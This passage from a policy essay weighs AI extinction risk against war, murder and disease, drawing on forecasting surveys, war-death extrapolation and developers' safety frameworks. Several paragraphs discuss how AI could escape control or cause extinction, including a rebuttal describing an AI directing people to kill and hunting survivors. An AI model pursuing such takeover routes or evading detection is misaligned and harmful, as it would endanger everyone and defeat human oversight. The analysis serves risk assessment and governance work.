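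| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Disease | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.07% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

Ord's figures should be higher than the others, because an existential catastrophe includes permanent losses that people survive. The 1% figure for disease is especially weak. According to Bridget Williams, who reported the tournament's results on disease, only seven specialists gave an answer in the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some of the experts through groups concerned with existential risk.

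AI comes first in all three columns, but whether it is worse than ordinary violence depends on the column. For the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the break-even probability is about 0.6%. The superforecasters' median for AI is below this, and the AI experts' median is about five times the break-even figure. So on expected deaths alone, AI is a greater danger than murder and war by the experts' median, but not by the superforecasters'.

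Forecasts from the 2022 tournament are still cited as if they were current. In its October 2026 report, the Lancet commission said that nuclear war and the malicious use of AI each carry a "non-zero" risk of human extinction this century. Anderson notes that the commission's odds for AI, 0.4% and 3%, come from the tournament, whose participants gave them before ChatGPT came out.

The institute's newer work, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks a large group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts every few months. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and policy researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts from May and June 2026 for a disaster in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The experts answered for a slow scenario,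 in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts are of mass death rather than extinction, but one can still compare them with deaths from violence. A 10% chance that at least 10% of humanity will die amounts to at least 82 million expected deaths. Violence at today's rate would kill about 44 million people by 2100. If AI progress is slow, expected deaths from AI could be as low as 16 million, so which danger is larger can depend on how fast AI develops.

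If progress is rapid, the median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Taken at face value, these numbers leave about 5 percentage points for everything other than AI in both cases. The experts therefore seem to think that AI would add to the existing dangers rather than replace them, though subtracting one median from another gives only a rough idea of what any expert believes.

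LEAP did not collect separate forecasts of nuclear war and disease, and other recent surveys cover AI alone. The best known, led by Grace, is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In one version, 1,321 people estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of future AI advances. Their median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

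*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a similar question and found a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. People who attend an evening event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. The organisers had also changed the wording to ask about AI that develops "unimpeded".

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a survey of 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%, and nine-tenths of the estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from much the same human writing, including earlier surveys and the arguments about them, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 241 independent forecasters would be.

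### Why forecasters disagree

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from practically zero to 99.9%, the figure given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They vary partly because "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of power or something broader, and partly because they cover different periods. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at over 10%, more than three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the whole period to 2100.

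But people who answer the same question also disagree, even after long discussion. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tournament's participants had four months and a financial incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither the experts nor the superforecasters persuaded the other group much.

A follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, brought together people concerned about AI and people who were sceptical. The two groups began about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers looked for events in the next few years that would bring their estimates closer, but one of the best they found was expected to narrow the gap by only about 1 point.

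Over a thousand years, the same two groups' estimates were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of their dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could become that dangerous and how much time people will have to respond. The timing affects the comparison with violence, because a risk that is mostly several centuries away adds little to the yearly figure now.

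General outlook also plays a part. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's summary, reports that people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for the others. If someone's estimates for AI and for disease both reflect a gloomy or cheerful temperament, their ranking of the two may be more informative than either number.

Very small probabilities are also hard to express. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of a percentage, their typical estimate of extinction by AI fell roughly a millionfold. Experts are probably less swayed by the format, but nobody knows how much less. The institute has also made mistakes with wording. The discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that it revised its report on an early LEAP question after a critic pointed out a problem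 with how the question asked panellists to predict one another's views.

Knowing which forecasters are usually right would help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares predictions with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, with superforecasters giving a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

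The superforecasters underestimated AI progress most, but this does not show that they also underestimate the danger from AI. The study found no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on extinction. A wrong forecast about the Mathematical Olympiad shows that AI improved faster than the forecaster expected, but extinction also depends on whether advanced AI will be misaligned and whether people could stop it.

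Waiting for the outcome wouldn't settle the matter either. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecaster who gave a 0.4% chance of extinction will have assigned 99.6% to what happened, and one who gave 3% will have assigned 97%. The ratio of those two probabilities is only 1.03, too small to show which forecaster had better judgment.

### Extrapolating from past wars

War at least has a long record, so some researchers estimate the chance of extinction from the death tolls of past wars. Because no war has killed everyone, they fit a curve to the sizes of known wars and extend it to larger ones.

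War deaths, like deaths from terrorism, have a fat tail. A power law is a simple curve with such a tail. If the yearly chance of losing at least a share *r*₀ of humanity is *P*₀, the chance of losing at least a larger share *r* is *P*₀ × (*r*₀ ÷ *r*)^*α*. The exponent *α* controls how quickly larger wars become rarer.

The researcher Vasco Grilo applied this general approach, with other curves as well, to yearly war deaths over about two centuries. His best guess for the chance that war kills everyone in a given year was 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ (about 1 in 16 trillion), which is a billion times smaller than the break-even probability. If his estimate is right, the chance of extinction adds practically nothing to the danger from war.

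Yet the result is extremely sensitive to the shape of the curve. In the worst year of Grilo's data, war killed about 0.3% of humanity, so extinction would kill about 330 times as many. Suppose war kills at least that 0.3% share in one year out of 200. With *α* equal to 1, the chance of extinction is then 0.5% ÷ 330, or about 0.0015% a year and 0.15% a century. *α* would have to average more than 4 between 0.3% and 100% to bring the chance down to Grilo's figure. The data contain no wars in that range, so we can't tell from them which exponent is right there.

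Steinhardt's rule for disasters of every kind, with an exponent of 1, gives an even higher figure. Extended from 1% of humanity to all of it, the rule implies a yearly chance of 2% × (1% ÷ 100%), or 0.02%, nearly three times the break-even probability. But this also extrapolates far beyond the evidence, and famines and epidemics kill in different ways from war. The last few thousand people on remote islands would be much harder to kill than the first few billion, so the true probability of a disaster probably drops steeply as its death toll approaches all of humanity.

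A deeper objection is that we can't learn from past wars what weapons nobody had would do. Nearly all of those wars took place without nuclear weapons, and in none did an army release a disease engineered to spread worldwide. Grilo answers that destructive power has not simply kept growing, and defences have improved along with weapons. By his figures, the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962, and the share of humanity that dies in conflicts has shown no clear trend since 1400.

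One critic asked what result the method would give for asteroids. Extrapolating from two centuries of asteroid deaths would imply that an impact killing a billion people was almost impossible, even though geologists know that such impacts occur. Grilo replied that the worst year for asteroid deaths was at least seven orders of magnitude short of extinction, while the worst year for war was only two and a half orders short. This makes extrapolation more reasonable for war than for asteroids, but 330-fold is still a large gap to extrapolate across.

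Even a small doubt about Grilo's method can raise the estimated risk far above the method's result. If there is a 1% chance that future wars will be of a new kind, with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing extinction, that possibility alone adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year. This is about 16 million times Grilo's estimate, but still only about one-seventieth of the break-even probability.

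The method is even less suitable for AI. Another critic argued that the same method, applied to deaths in car and factory accidents, would also prove that machines will never wipe out humanity. Grilo agreed that this would be a mistake, because advanced AI is more like a new species than like a car, and the arrival of a new species has often caused extinctions. Past wars were all between human groups, so they are a poor guide to conflict with an opponent that has quite different needs.

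### Whether people remain the main danger

Even if AI adds to the danger of extinction, people might still account for most of it. Sotos (2021) argues this in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* by distinguishing an intelligence from the tools it can use. A superintelligence with no connection to the world could not harm anyone. Stalin, who was not superintelligent, killed about a million people in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services, and he could not have done so in Switzerland.

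Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, thinks biotechnology is among the most dangerous tools. A malicious superintelligence might design a plague, but malicious people will be able to do so before superintelligence exists, using what he calls "savant" software, which is better than people at only one or a few tasks. He therefore wants to protect the tools first, whoever might use them.

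He also calculates how much a superintelligence would add. If *N* people could each end civilisation, and each has a yearly chance *P* of doing so, the median time until civilisation ends is

ln 0.5 ÷ (*N* ln(1 − *P*)).

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a *P* of one in a million, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same *P* as a biologist shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

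The small effect comes from assuming that a superintelligence is about as likely as a biologist to end civilisation. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% yearly chance of doing so, which he says would be equivalent to about 50,000 biologists. He thinks a world with that many dangerous biologists is likelier than such a superintelligence and would come sooner. But adding this superintelligence to 3,000 biologists in his formula would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. The formula can support either side, depending on the value of *P* chosen for the AI.

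His figure for people also looks too high. A *P* of one in a million means a biologist is nearly as likely to end civilisation in a given year as an average person was to carry out a terrorist attack of any kind in the 2010s, when the world had roughly one attack a year for every 700,000 people. Rich Western countries had about one for every three million. Most of these attacks killed nobody, and terrorists usually have political aims that would make no sense if everyone died. Accidents could raise the biologists' rate, but probably not enough to justify his figure.

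The record of biological weapons is also fairly reassuring. Williams reports that the tournament's forecasters mostly started from a base rate of zero, because no terrorist group is known to have killed a thousand people with a biological weapon. The Japanese state did, in China during the Second World War. Several forecasters doubted that states would want a weapon they couldn't aim. But better technology could overcome that limit, and it wouldn't deter a group that wanted to kill everyone.

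Sotos also argues that if people already have a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, even the most murderous AI can add only 1%. This is true, but AI could add much more if the danger from people is only a few per cent, as most of the forecasts suggest. These objections weaken his practical advice less than his ranking of the two dangers, because screening orders for dangerous DNA would make an attack harder for a terrorist or an AI.

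*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) traces the danger to general intelligence itself. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and already faces threats of its own making. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, and cyanobacteria billions, without anything like human intelligence. Klotz does not claim that humanity is doomed, but suggests that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species using it.

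His comparison favours the crabs because he chose lineages known for lasting. Countless others without general intelligence died out. Horseshoe crabs are also a group of species rather than one, and a single mammal species typically lasts only about a million years. There is only one generally intelligent species to study, and it is still alive, so biologists can't establish whether intelligence shortens or lengthens a species' survival. Intelligence might also let people deflect an asteroid.

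Klotz says that even a well-aligned artificial general intelligence would inherit the problem. If he is right that intelligence is dangerous in itself, creating more of it increases the danger, and humanity's record is a reason to worry about AI rather than to worry about people instead.

### Whether AI could kill everyone

Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, doubts that even a hostile AI could kill every human. Vermeer is a scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that advised on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that no scenario would conclusively show AI to be an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

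They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably fail to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to make all farmland radioactive.

Disease was more plausible. A germ that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. The researchers thought that a combination of designed germs could kill nearly everyone it infected, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for people, if an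 AI could get factories to make them without anyone noticing.

In his Scientific American article, Vermeer writes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as a goal, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its plan, and keep operating after society collapsed. He thinks all four would be very difficult, but that someone might build an AI that could do them, perhaps by accident.

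The fullest reply, Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argues that an AI that had already taken control would not need to act quickly. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. It could then hunt down isolated survivors over centuries. Past genocides needed no advanced technology once the killers controlled the territory.

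This reply is persuasive if the AI has secure control, but that is a large assumption. The main difficulty would then be taking over rather than killing everyone, and an AI that had taken over might have no reason to kill people who could no longer threaten it. A permanent takeover would also remain a danger even if extinction were shown to be hard to cause.

Vermeer's doubts barely change the break-even calculation if one counts only deaths, because a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would cause almost as many deaths as extinction. They matter far more to someone who, like Parfit, cares mainly about whether there will be future generations.

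The same obstacles apply to people. A government or terrorist group that wanted to end humanity would also have too few warheads and struggle to reach people on scattered islands, and its own members would be dying too. An AI with its own robots and power stations could carry on after human society had collapsed. If extinction is as hard to cause as Vermeer thinks, both AI and people are less likely to cause it, but the danger from people probably falls further.

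### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Deaths that people cause with AI's help can count towards either danger, so anyone who adds up forecasts may count them twice. The Lancet commission's main worry about AI, for example, was malicious use, including by people who want biological weapons. Another forecaster could list an AI-assisted biological attack under engineered disease.

War is just as hard to classify. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes how AI could raise the stakes of rivalry between great powers, produce weapons more destructive than nuclear ones, or undermine deterrence through automated mistakes. People would start and fight these wars, but some would not have happened without AI.

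Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 10%. Of this, 3 percentage points come from people acting without AI, 3 from people using AI to do something they couldn't otherwise have done, and 4 from AI acting against everyone's wishes. Deliberate human action accounts for 6 of the 10 points, and AI is necessary for 7. Adding 6 and 7 gives 13 rather than 10 because both include the 3 points from people using AI.

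The LEAP experts disagreed about this. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, those who attributed most of the risk to AI thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others regarded nuclear war and pandemics as substantial dangers in their own right. Their forecasts may differ partly because they categorized the same events differently. In the invented example, AI's share of the total would be 70% under the first approach, but 40% if one counted only cases where AI acted by itself.

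Something similar may have affected the 2022 tournament. Experts estimated a much higher chance of extinction by disease than superforecasters did, yet the two groups gave fairly similar answers about laboratory leaks and biological attacks by states and terrorists. Williams suggests that the experts may have been thinking of routes that those questions didn't cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. If so, part of their estimate for disease was a risk from AI, and adding their disease and AI estimates would count that part twice.

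Forecasters could avoid the problem by giving separate figures for people without AI, people using AI, and AI acting on its own. The distinction also matters for prevention, because in the example, perfect alignment with users' wishes would remove the 4 points from AI acting on its own but leave the 3 points from people using AI.

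## Which baseline should decide whether AI risk is acceptable

Suppose forecasters could distinguish the danger of AI acting on its own from the danger people pose, and the danger from AI turned out to be smaller. Under a common rule, AI would be acceptable because humanity already lives with a greater danger.

Three probabilities of extinction over the next hundred years are enough to test this rule. Let *h* be the risk from people if nobody builds advanced AI, *h′* the risk from people once such AI exists, and *a* the risk that AI adds by acting on its own. The risk that someone uses AI to make a plague counts towards *h′*.

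### Adding one risk to another

Humanity survives only if it escapes both dangers. If they are independent, the total risk is

1 − (1 − *h′*)(1 − *a*).

For example, say *h* is 2%. AI helps to prevent wars, which lowers the risk from people to 1.5%, but AI itself adds a risk of 1%. The total chance of extinction is then 1 − 0.985 × 0.99, or about 2.5%. Everyone is worse off than at 2%, even though AI is only half as dangerous as people were without it.

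The total falls below *h* only if *a* is less than (*h* − *h′*) ÷ (1 − *h′*), which is about 0.5% here. When the risks are small, this limit is roughly the amount of human danger that AI removes. In every row of the table below, AI is less dangerous than people would have been without it, but the total falls only in the first row.

| Effect of AI on the danger from people | *h* | *h′* | *a* | Total risk |
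|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all of it | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Removes a quarter of it | 2% | 1.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Removes none of it | 2% | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| Increases it | 2% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 2.6% |

When *h′* is zero, the limit on *a* is *h*, so the human baseline gives the right answer. A self-driving car that replaces a drunk driver is close to this case. But when AI removes none of the human danger, any risk it adds increases the total danger.

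The rule is more reliable for rejecting AI than for approving it. The total can't be lower than *a*, so an AI more dangerous than people always makes extinction more likely. By Ord's estimates, misaligned AI is a greater danger than all others combined, so AI fails even this lenient test.

The rule also becomes more permissive as the world gets more dangerous. If relations between the nuclear powers broke down and *h* rose from 2% to 4%, AI developers could double the risk they imposed and still pass. But people in that world would have more reason to avoid a new danger, since they would already be in greater danger.

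The two dangers may not be independent. The same reckless rivalry between countries might lead to a world war or to an AI takeover, so AI might destroy the world in some cases where people would have destroyed it anyway. The total risk would then be lower than the formula gives. But in the example, it would stay at 2% only if half of AI's 1% risk fell in such cases.

A higher risk of extinction doesn't by itself make AI unacceptable, because AI may also save lives. The extra half a percentage point of risk amounts to about 40 million expected deaths among people now alive. Around 62 million people die every year, so an AI that postponed 1% of deaths over the century by several decades would arguably do more good than harm. If ten future generations count as much as the present one, the expected deaths rise to about 440 million, and AI would have to postpone about 7% of deaths.

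The value of *a* is not fixed either. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice". Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that people can change the size of the risk, so they have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the point about choice is sound. If developers could cut *a* from 1% to 0.2% at a reasonable cost, the total in the example would be 1.7% instead of 2.5%. The 1% version would be hard to defend, however dangerous people are. The most useful baseline for a decision is therefore the best available alternative, which may be no AI, or the same AI built more slowly and carefully.

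### When AI replaces a person

When AI could do a job people already do, the best alternative to using it is often to leave the job with them. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that an organisation should compare an AI system with the process it would replace before making the change. They note that people may regard a long-standing process as safe only by convention, without having measured its errors. Demanding perfection from the new system while ignoring the faults of the old one could keep a worse process in place.

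The comparison has to cover total harm. If robotaxis are 20% safer per mile than the drivers they replace, but so cheap that people travel 30% further, 4% more people get hurt (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a standard for systems whose failure can kill, especially in defence. They argue that AI fails unpredictably and differently from people, so its ability to do a person's job isn't evidence that it fails as safely as a person would. They add that earlier risk research didn't compare machines with human error, because the systems it studied, such as nuclear reactors, did work that people couldn't do.

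This objection is a good one against comparing success rates. It is weaker against comparing harm, since a death is equally bad whether a person or a machine caused it. But measuring the harm from rare and unfamiliar failures takes a lot of experience. Waymo gained that experience over hundreds of millions of miles, but an army can't safely let an AI run a nuclear arsenal to learn how it fails.

### What regulators require

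The French GAMAB rule for railways applies to a system as a whole, so new signalling may be worse than the old in one respect if it makes up for that in another. The rule suits railways because there is usually a similar system to compare a new one with. It also tends to make travel safer over time, since each improved system can become the standard for the next.

A nuclear power station adds to the dangers its neighbours already face. Under goals that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the neighbours' risk of prompt death from other accidents, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of fatal cancer from other causes. The average American then had a yearly risk of accidental death of about 5 in 10,000, so the first limit comes to about 1 in 2 million a year.

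The example's 1% chance of extinction over a century works out to an annual risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 for every person on Earth. That is 200 times the nuclear limit, without giving any extra weight to everyone dying together.

The commission's second goal, for society as a whole, is that nuclear power should be no more dangerous than competing ways of generating electricity and shouldn't add significantly to society's other risks.

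Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for driverless vehicles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. They must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. Cheap robotaxis would fail this second test if they drove more safely than people but added so much traffic that the roads became more dangerous overall.

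Under all of these rules, a new danger can be unacceptable even if an old one is larger. British safety law goes further and requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces it, generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a firm has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The owner of the chlorine tank in the earlier example would have to buy the £50,000 valve even if the tank was already much less dangerous than the road.

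AI companies could work with similar limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a scheme with two thresholds. Risk above the higher one is unacceptable under any circumstances, and between the two a developer may proceed only with specific safety measures. AI risk is harder to estimate than the risk from a reactor, because engineers can test a reactor's valves and pumps. Credible estimates of the risk of AI takeover differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for such uncertainty.

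### Chosen and imposed risks

The American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behaviour how much risk they accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the benefits of activities such as flying, hunting, smoking and using electricity with the deaths they caused per hour of exposure. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when others impose them, as a power company does. He also found that the accepted risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

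Inferring acceptance from behaviour assumes that people knew the risks and could have avoided them, which was hardly true of many smokers in the 1960s. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies. Their respondents also tolerated more risk from voluntary activities, but their tolerance depended too on how familiar the risks were and how well people understood them. The respondents thought many existing risks were unacceptably high.

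Murder and war are imposed risks, as AI takeover would be, so Starr's ratio is no reason to fear AI more than war. But the human baseline has a serious problem, because people have never agreed to the present level of violence. They outlaw murder, pay for police and sign treaties to prevent wars. The violence that remains is what they have failed to prevent, so it is poor evidence of how much more danger they would accept.

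To study what risk people would accept from self-driving cars, Peng Liu and colleagues presented 499 people with various levels of traffic risk, from either human drivers or self-driving cars, for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019). Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for people to tolerate them equally. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's traffic risk. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, which meets the first standard but falls far short of the second.

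Azim Shariff and colleagues (2021) found similarly high demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. Some of those people are wrong, but most drivers can be safer than average if a few terrible ones raise the average crash rate enough. If a driver with half the average risk switches to a car that is 20% safer than average, her risk rises by 60%.

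Strict safety standards can also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND (2017) compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over the following decades. This is a strong argument for a human baseline where AI replaces people, because people keep causing accidents while a safer AI is developed. By contrast, waiting to build an AI that might seize power delays whatever benefits it would bring, but doesn't leave a more dangerous alternative in use.

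It also matters who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West report Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should only measure the risk, and elected institutions should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that with AI, the companies that create the risk also set the limits on it.

### Marginal risk in AI developers' policies

Most leading AI developers have published a safety framework, a policy describing the severe risks they watch for and the safeguards they will use. They choose which risks to include partly by considering marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says these frameworks are especially useful where a model adds such danger.

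The baselines vary even within one company's policy. The table gives examples from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Developer | Danger | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices making known biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | Loss of control | The abilities of expert humans |
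| Anthropic | Teams making new biological or chemical weapons | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic | AI that speeds up AI research | The pace of progress without much help from AI |
| Google | Misuse | Includes other models already available to the public |

Driving as well as a careful person can be a reason to release a self-driving car, but under OpenAI's human baseline for loss of control, matching human ability can be a reason to restrict a model. A model that matches an expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably avoid detection belongs in a higher risk tier, because those abilities would help it escape control.

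The most disputed baseline is a competitor's model. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a framework took some account of competitors in this way. OpenAI's policy allowed it to weaken its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to admit this publicly and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival already had, although it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium".

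A reasonable argument for this is that if a terrorist can download a capable model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on an equally capable one will inconvenience honest users and protect almost nobody.

Anthropic's policy has changed more than most. The first version, in 2023, left other companies' language models out of the baseline, on the grounds that a rival's dangerous model didn't make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company also promised to pause if it didn't have adequate protections ready before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers did. It explains that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace,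 and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

Such a pause could leave the world less safe, but every developer, including the careless ones, can make the same argument by pointing to the others. *Marginal risk is BS* observes that there are only three to ten developers at the frontier, so one developer's marginal risk should be about a tenth to a third of the total.

In the comments under *Marginal risk is BS*, a critic disputed this with an example of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Removing one developer lowers it to 96%, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points. The critic's arithmetic is right, but the example is also a good argument against relying on marginal risk, because each developer can truthfully claim to have made little difference even though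 a catastrophe is almost certain.

Williams and colleagues give more practical reasons why a competitor baseline could increase total risk. Companies can't easily check one another's safeguards, so they may relax their own by mistake. Some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and people may be able to do more damage with two models together than with either alone. If many companies have the same clause, one careless release could lead them all to lower their safeguards at once. An aviation regulator would be unlikely to relax an airline's safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

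Google's policy is to consider other companies' models when judging whether safeguards against misuse are adequate for a release, but the policy doesn't list them as a consideration for models that could automate AI research. This distinction is sensible because a terrorist needs only one model, so a second may add little danger, while a second AI system that might escape control is an additional danger.

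The small increases that a rising baseline permits can also compound. If developers accept any model that increases the risk by up to 10% compared with the models already on the market, ten releases can raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level (1.1¹⁰), even though every developer has kept to the limit. GAMAB doesn't allow these increases, because each new system has to be at least as safe as the last.

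*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state which kind of baseline they use and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns more broadly that the industry's emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

Comparing a new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, would show how much the danger has grown. But it can't show whether holding back that model would help, because the measured increase includes everything that earlier models already made possible. A fixed baseline will also become harder to use as fewer people remember how to work without AI. Developers therefore also need to compare the model with the tools already available, to judge what a particular decision would change.

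AI companies also need a limit on total risk, because without one they can't tell whether a small addition is acceptable. Most have been reluctant to set one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any condition that an outsider could check.

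Anthropic has added some safeguards against abusing the marginal argument. They make its reasoning more honest but don't cap the total risk. The company promises to admit when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. If Anthropic has a model able to automate AI research and a clear lead over its rivals, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

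Anthropic may soon have to apply a baseline for acceptable risk. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-assisted research, judging by the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The company did not think its newest released model had met the threshold by itself. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A developer that looked only at its marginal risk would have less reason to pause, because rivals could go on releasing similar models.

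### The argument from human frailty

People design AI, sell it, regulate it and misuse it. One could therefore see the danger from AI as just another danger from people, and conclude that the way to deal with it is to deal with human failings. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the argument from human frailty. By frailty they mean limited knowledge and poor judgment as well as vices such as recklessness, in organisations as well as individuals. In outline, the argument is:

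1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do this anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios such as AI takeover.

The first premise may be false. Swoboda and colleagues imagine several research teams that each act reasonably but whose discoveries are dangerous in combination. AI systems might also make some of the discoveries themselves. A defender of the premise could answer that failing to coordinate, or leaving research to machines, is a human frailty too. But if every mistake and oversight counts as human frailty, the premise is true of any technology and we learn nothing about AI from it.

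The second premise is doubtful because removing a necessary condition isn't always practical. Every house fire needs oxygen, but nobody prevents house fires by removing the oxygen. Some human limitations may be just as hard to remove. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so much about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If the experts can't agree on whether the danger is real, it would be rash to rely on everyone else becoming wise enough to avoid it.

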